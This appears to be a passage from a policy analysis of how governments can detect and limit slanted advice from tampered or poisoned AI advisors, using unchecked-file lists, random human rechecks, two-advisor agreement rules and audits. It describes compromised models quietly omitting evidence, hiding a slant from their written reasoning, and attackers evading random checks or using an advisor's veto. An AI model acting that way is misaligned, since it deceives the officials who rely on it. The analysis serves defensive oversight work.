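Links from each claim to its source help an official check a summary but don't show what it leaves out. If the summary omits injury statistics that appear in only one of 40 files, an official who opens five files at random has a 12.5% chance of finding them. A list of the files that the summary never cites would narrow the search. Ordinary software should produce that list, since a compromised model might leave a file off it.

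Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Readers would then at least know that two apparently separate reports might have come from the same model, but not whether either was slanted.

Officials could also write down a provisional view before they open the AI's note, but the evidence that this protects them is weak. In Choi's experiment, savers divided up their pensions before seeing any advice, and the advice still moved them 37% of the way towards its recommendation. No group saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether choosing first reduced the effect. Written first views would also let a manager compare them with final views over many decisions and see whether the advisor keeps moving staff towards the same supplier. Recording them takes extra time, and an official new to a subject may have no view worth recording.

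A stronger check is to have an analyst work from the original files without AI. Tampering with the advisor can't affect this analysis, although a false document in the files still can. Since it would be too expensive for every decision, a department could reserve it for irreversible ones and a random sample of the rest. If analysts recheck 5% of decisions, the chance that their sample includes at least one of *m* tampered decisions is

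1 − 0.95ᵐ

If a department checks a random 5% of decisions, it has a 64% chance of including at least one of 20 tampered decisions, but a 5% chance if there is just one. Random checks are therefore a reasonable defence against a broad slant but a poor one against an attacker who wants to influence a single contract. The department also has to keep people who can do the work themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI may erode that ability, and Higgins wants early-warning systems to remain usable without AI.

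### Adding a second advisor

A second AI advisor is a cheaper safeguard. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers so staff can use one company's AI to check another's work.

In the basic example, 30% of measures are good, and the compromised advisor recommends 90% of those and 40% of bad ones. Suppose the official adds the honest advisor, which recommends only 10% of bad ones, and approves a measure only if both recommend it. If the two make their mistakes independently,

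wrong approvals = 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2.8%

good approvals = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3%

Wrong approvals fall from 28% to 2.8% of cases, and good approvals from 27% to 24.3%.

| Advice the official receives | Wrong approvals | Good approvals | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised advisor alone | 28% | 27% | 31% |
| Compromised and honest advisors | 2.8% | 24.3% | 8.5% |
| Honest advisor, and one altered to recommend everything | 7% | 27% | 10% |
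| Honest advisor, and one altered to recommend nothing | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Two advisors with the same compromise | 28% | 27% | 31% |

*All figures are shares of all measures considered. With two advisors, the official approves a measure only if both recommend it.*

An official who acts only when both advisors agree makes fewer mistakes with one compromised and one honest advisor (8.5%) than with a single honest advisor (10%). Even if the compromised advisor recommended everything, the official would do no worse than with the honest one alone. But this rule gives each advisor a veto, so an attacker who wants to block measures, such as a supplier trying to keep a rival's product out, only has to make the compromised advisor withhold its recommendation.

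It would be safer to have a person investigate whenever the advisors disagree. Two honest advisors would disagree on 18% of measures, and an honest and a compromised one on about 35%. By the rule of thumb for comparing two groups, about 110 measures in each group would be enough to detect that difference. The department might then discover the tampering as well as avoid some of its effects. However, it would have to investigate many measures, nearly one in five even if neither advisor were compromised.

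### When rival companies' models fail together

If both advisors are compromised in the same way, they recommend the same bad measures, and wrong approvals stay at 28%. This can happen even if rival companies built them, because both may read the same doctored document or have learned from the same poisoned web pages. One company's filters may catch the poisoned pages when another's don't, but buying from two companies doesn't guarantee this.

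There is good evidence that different companies' models make similar ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong on one set of test questions. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known at the time of the study. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper suggests shared training data as one cause. These figures probably overstate the models' similarity, because an unexpected event makes any reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

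*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.396 between the errors of models from different families. If *n* advisors have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At that correlation, ten advisors are worth about 2.2, and two are worth about 1.4.

These studies measured honest mistakes, which matter less here than a shared source of tampering. Suppose an honest version of the first advisor would have wrongly recommended 10% of bad measures, and the second advisor also recommends 60% of those. Its remaining mistakes fall evenly on the other bad measures, including the extra 30% that the tampering makes the first advisor recommend. Wrong approvals would then be

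0.7 × (0.06 + 0.30 × 0.04 / 0.90) ≈ 5.1%

That is nearly twice the 2.8% for independent advisors, but far below the 28% for two advisors with the same compromise. A department should therefore worry more about what the two advisors read than about whether they share ordinary weaknesses. It could give submissions from interested companies to only one advisor and have the other work from official statistics. Higgins similarly suggests using several algorithms trained on different data for early-warning systems.

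A department that uses two AI advisors from different providers should still measure how independent they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how different their models are. The department could put a false statistic in a set of test files and count how often both advisors repeat it.

### What governments and companies have proposed or adopted

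Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government:

- Pay for exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private specialists try to poison their models. These would start with one or two volunteers, and by the third year could become compulsory for companies with large federal contracts.
- Write voluntary security standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would cover attackers with about ten people and up to $1 million, and the highest would cover states able to use 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion.
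- Create a centre where AI companies and security agencies can share information about attacks, with legal protection so that companies don't risk breaking competition law by describing a poisoning attempt.
- Fund research on detecting tampered models, securing the systems that train them, and working safely with models that nobody fully trusts.

These measures would cover tampering with an advisor's weights, training data or standing instructions. But they focus on AI developers and would do much less about a doctored consultation response or a false memory in one official's assistant. Monitoring models in use could catch some tampering that earlier checks missed.

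Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend its autonomy directive to decision-support software and to buy only systems that resist manipulation and produce readable records of their reasoning. Against slanted advice, resistance to manipulation seems more useful than readable records, because a model can slant a decision without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Some governments restrict foreign models. In February 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, largely because of concern about a foreign government's access to users' data. Such a ban also removes one possible source of slanted advice, the foreign developer and anyone who can give it orders. But a domestic model can still read a planted document or learn from poisoned web pages. The ban may also miss a domestic product built on a foreign model's weights, unless the supplier has to disclose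 where the weights came from.

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord deals with companies' control of their own models. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor and give oversight to an independent board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. According to Reuters, the White House said in December that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of that month and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

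The accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems as risks, but doesn't mention tampering with advice. Its general aim is that a company's technology "behaves as intended", which could cover a loyalty that an outsider or a rogue employee had planted. But if the company's leaders wanted the slant, the model would be behaving as they intended. The board committee might object if it found out, but its members are directors of the company. The congressional evaluator that the Foundation for American Innovation proposes would answer to someone outside the company.

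An auditor could still test for slanted advice if the standards required it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that testers state what access the attacker has and report how often the attack makes the system fail at its purpose. For a government advisor, testers might report how often an attack causes a summary to omit the injury statistics. But the accord's auditors will examine the AI companies, not the departments where planted documents and false memories would distort the advice.
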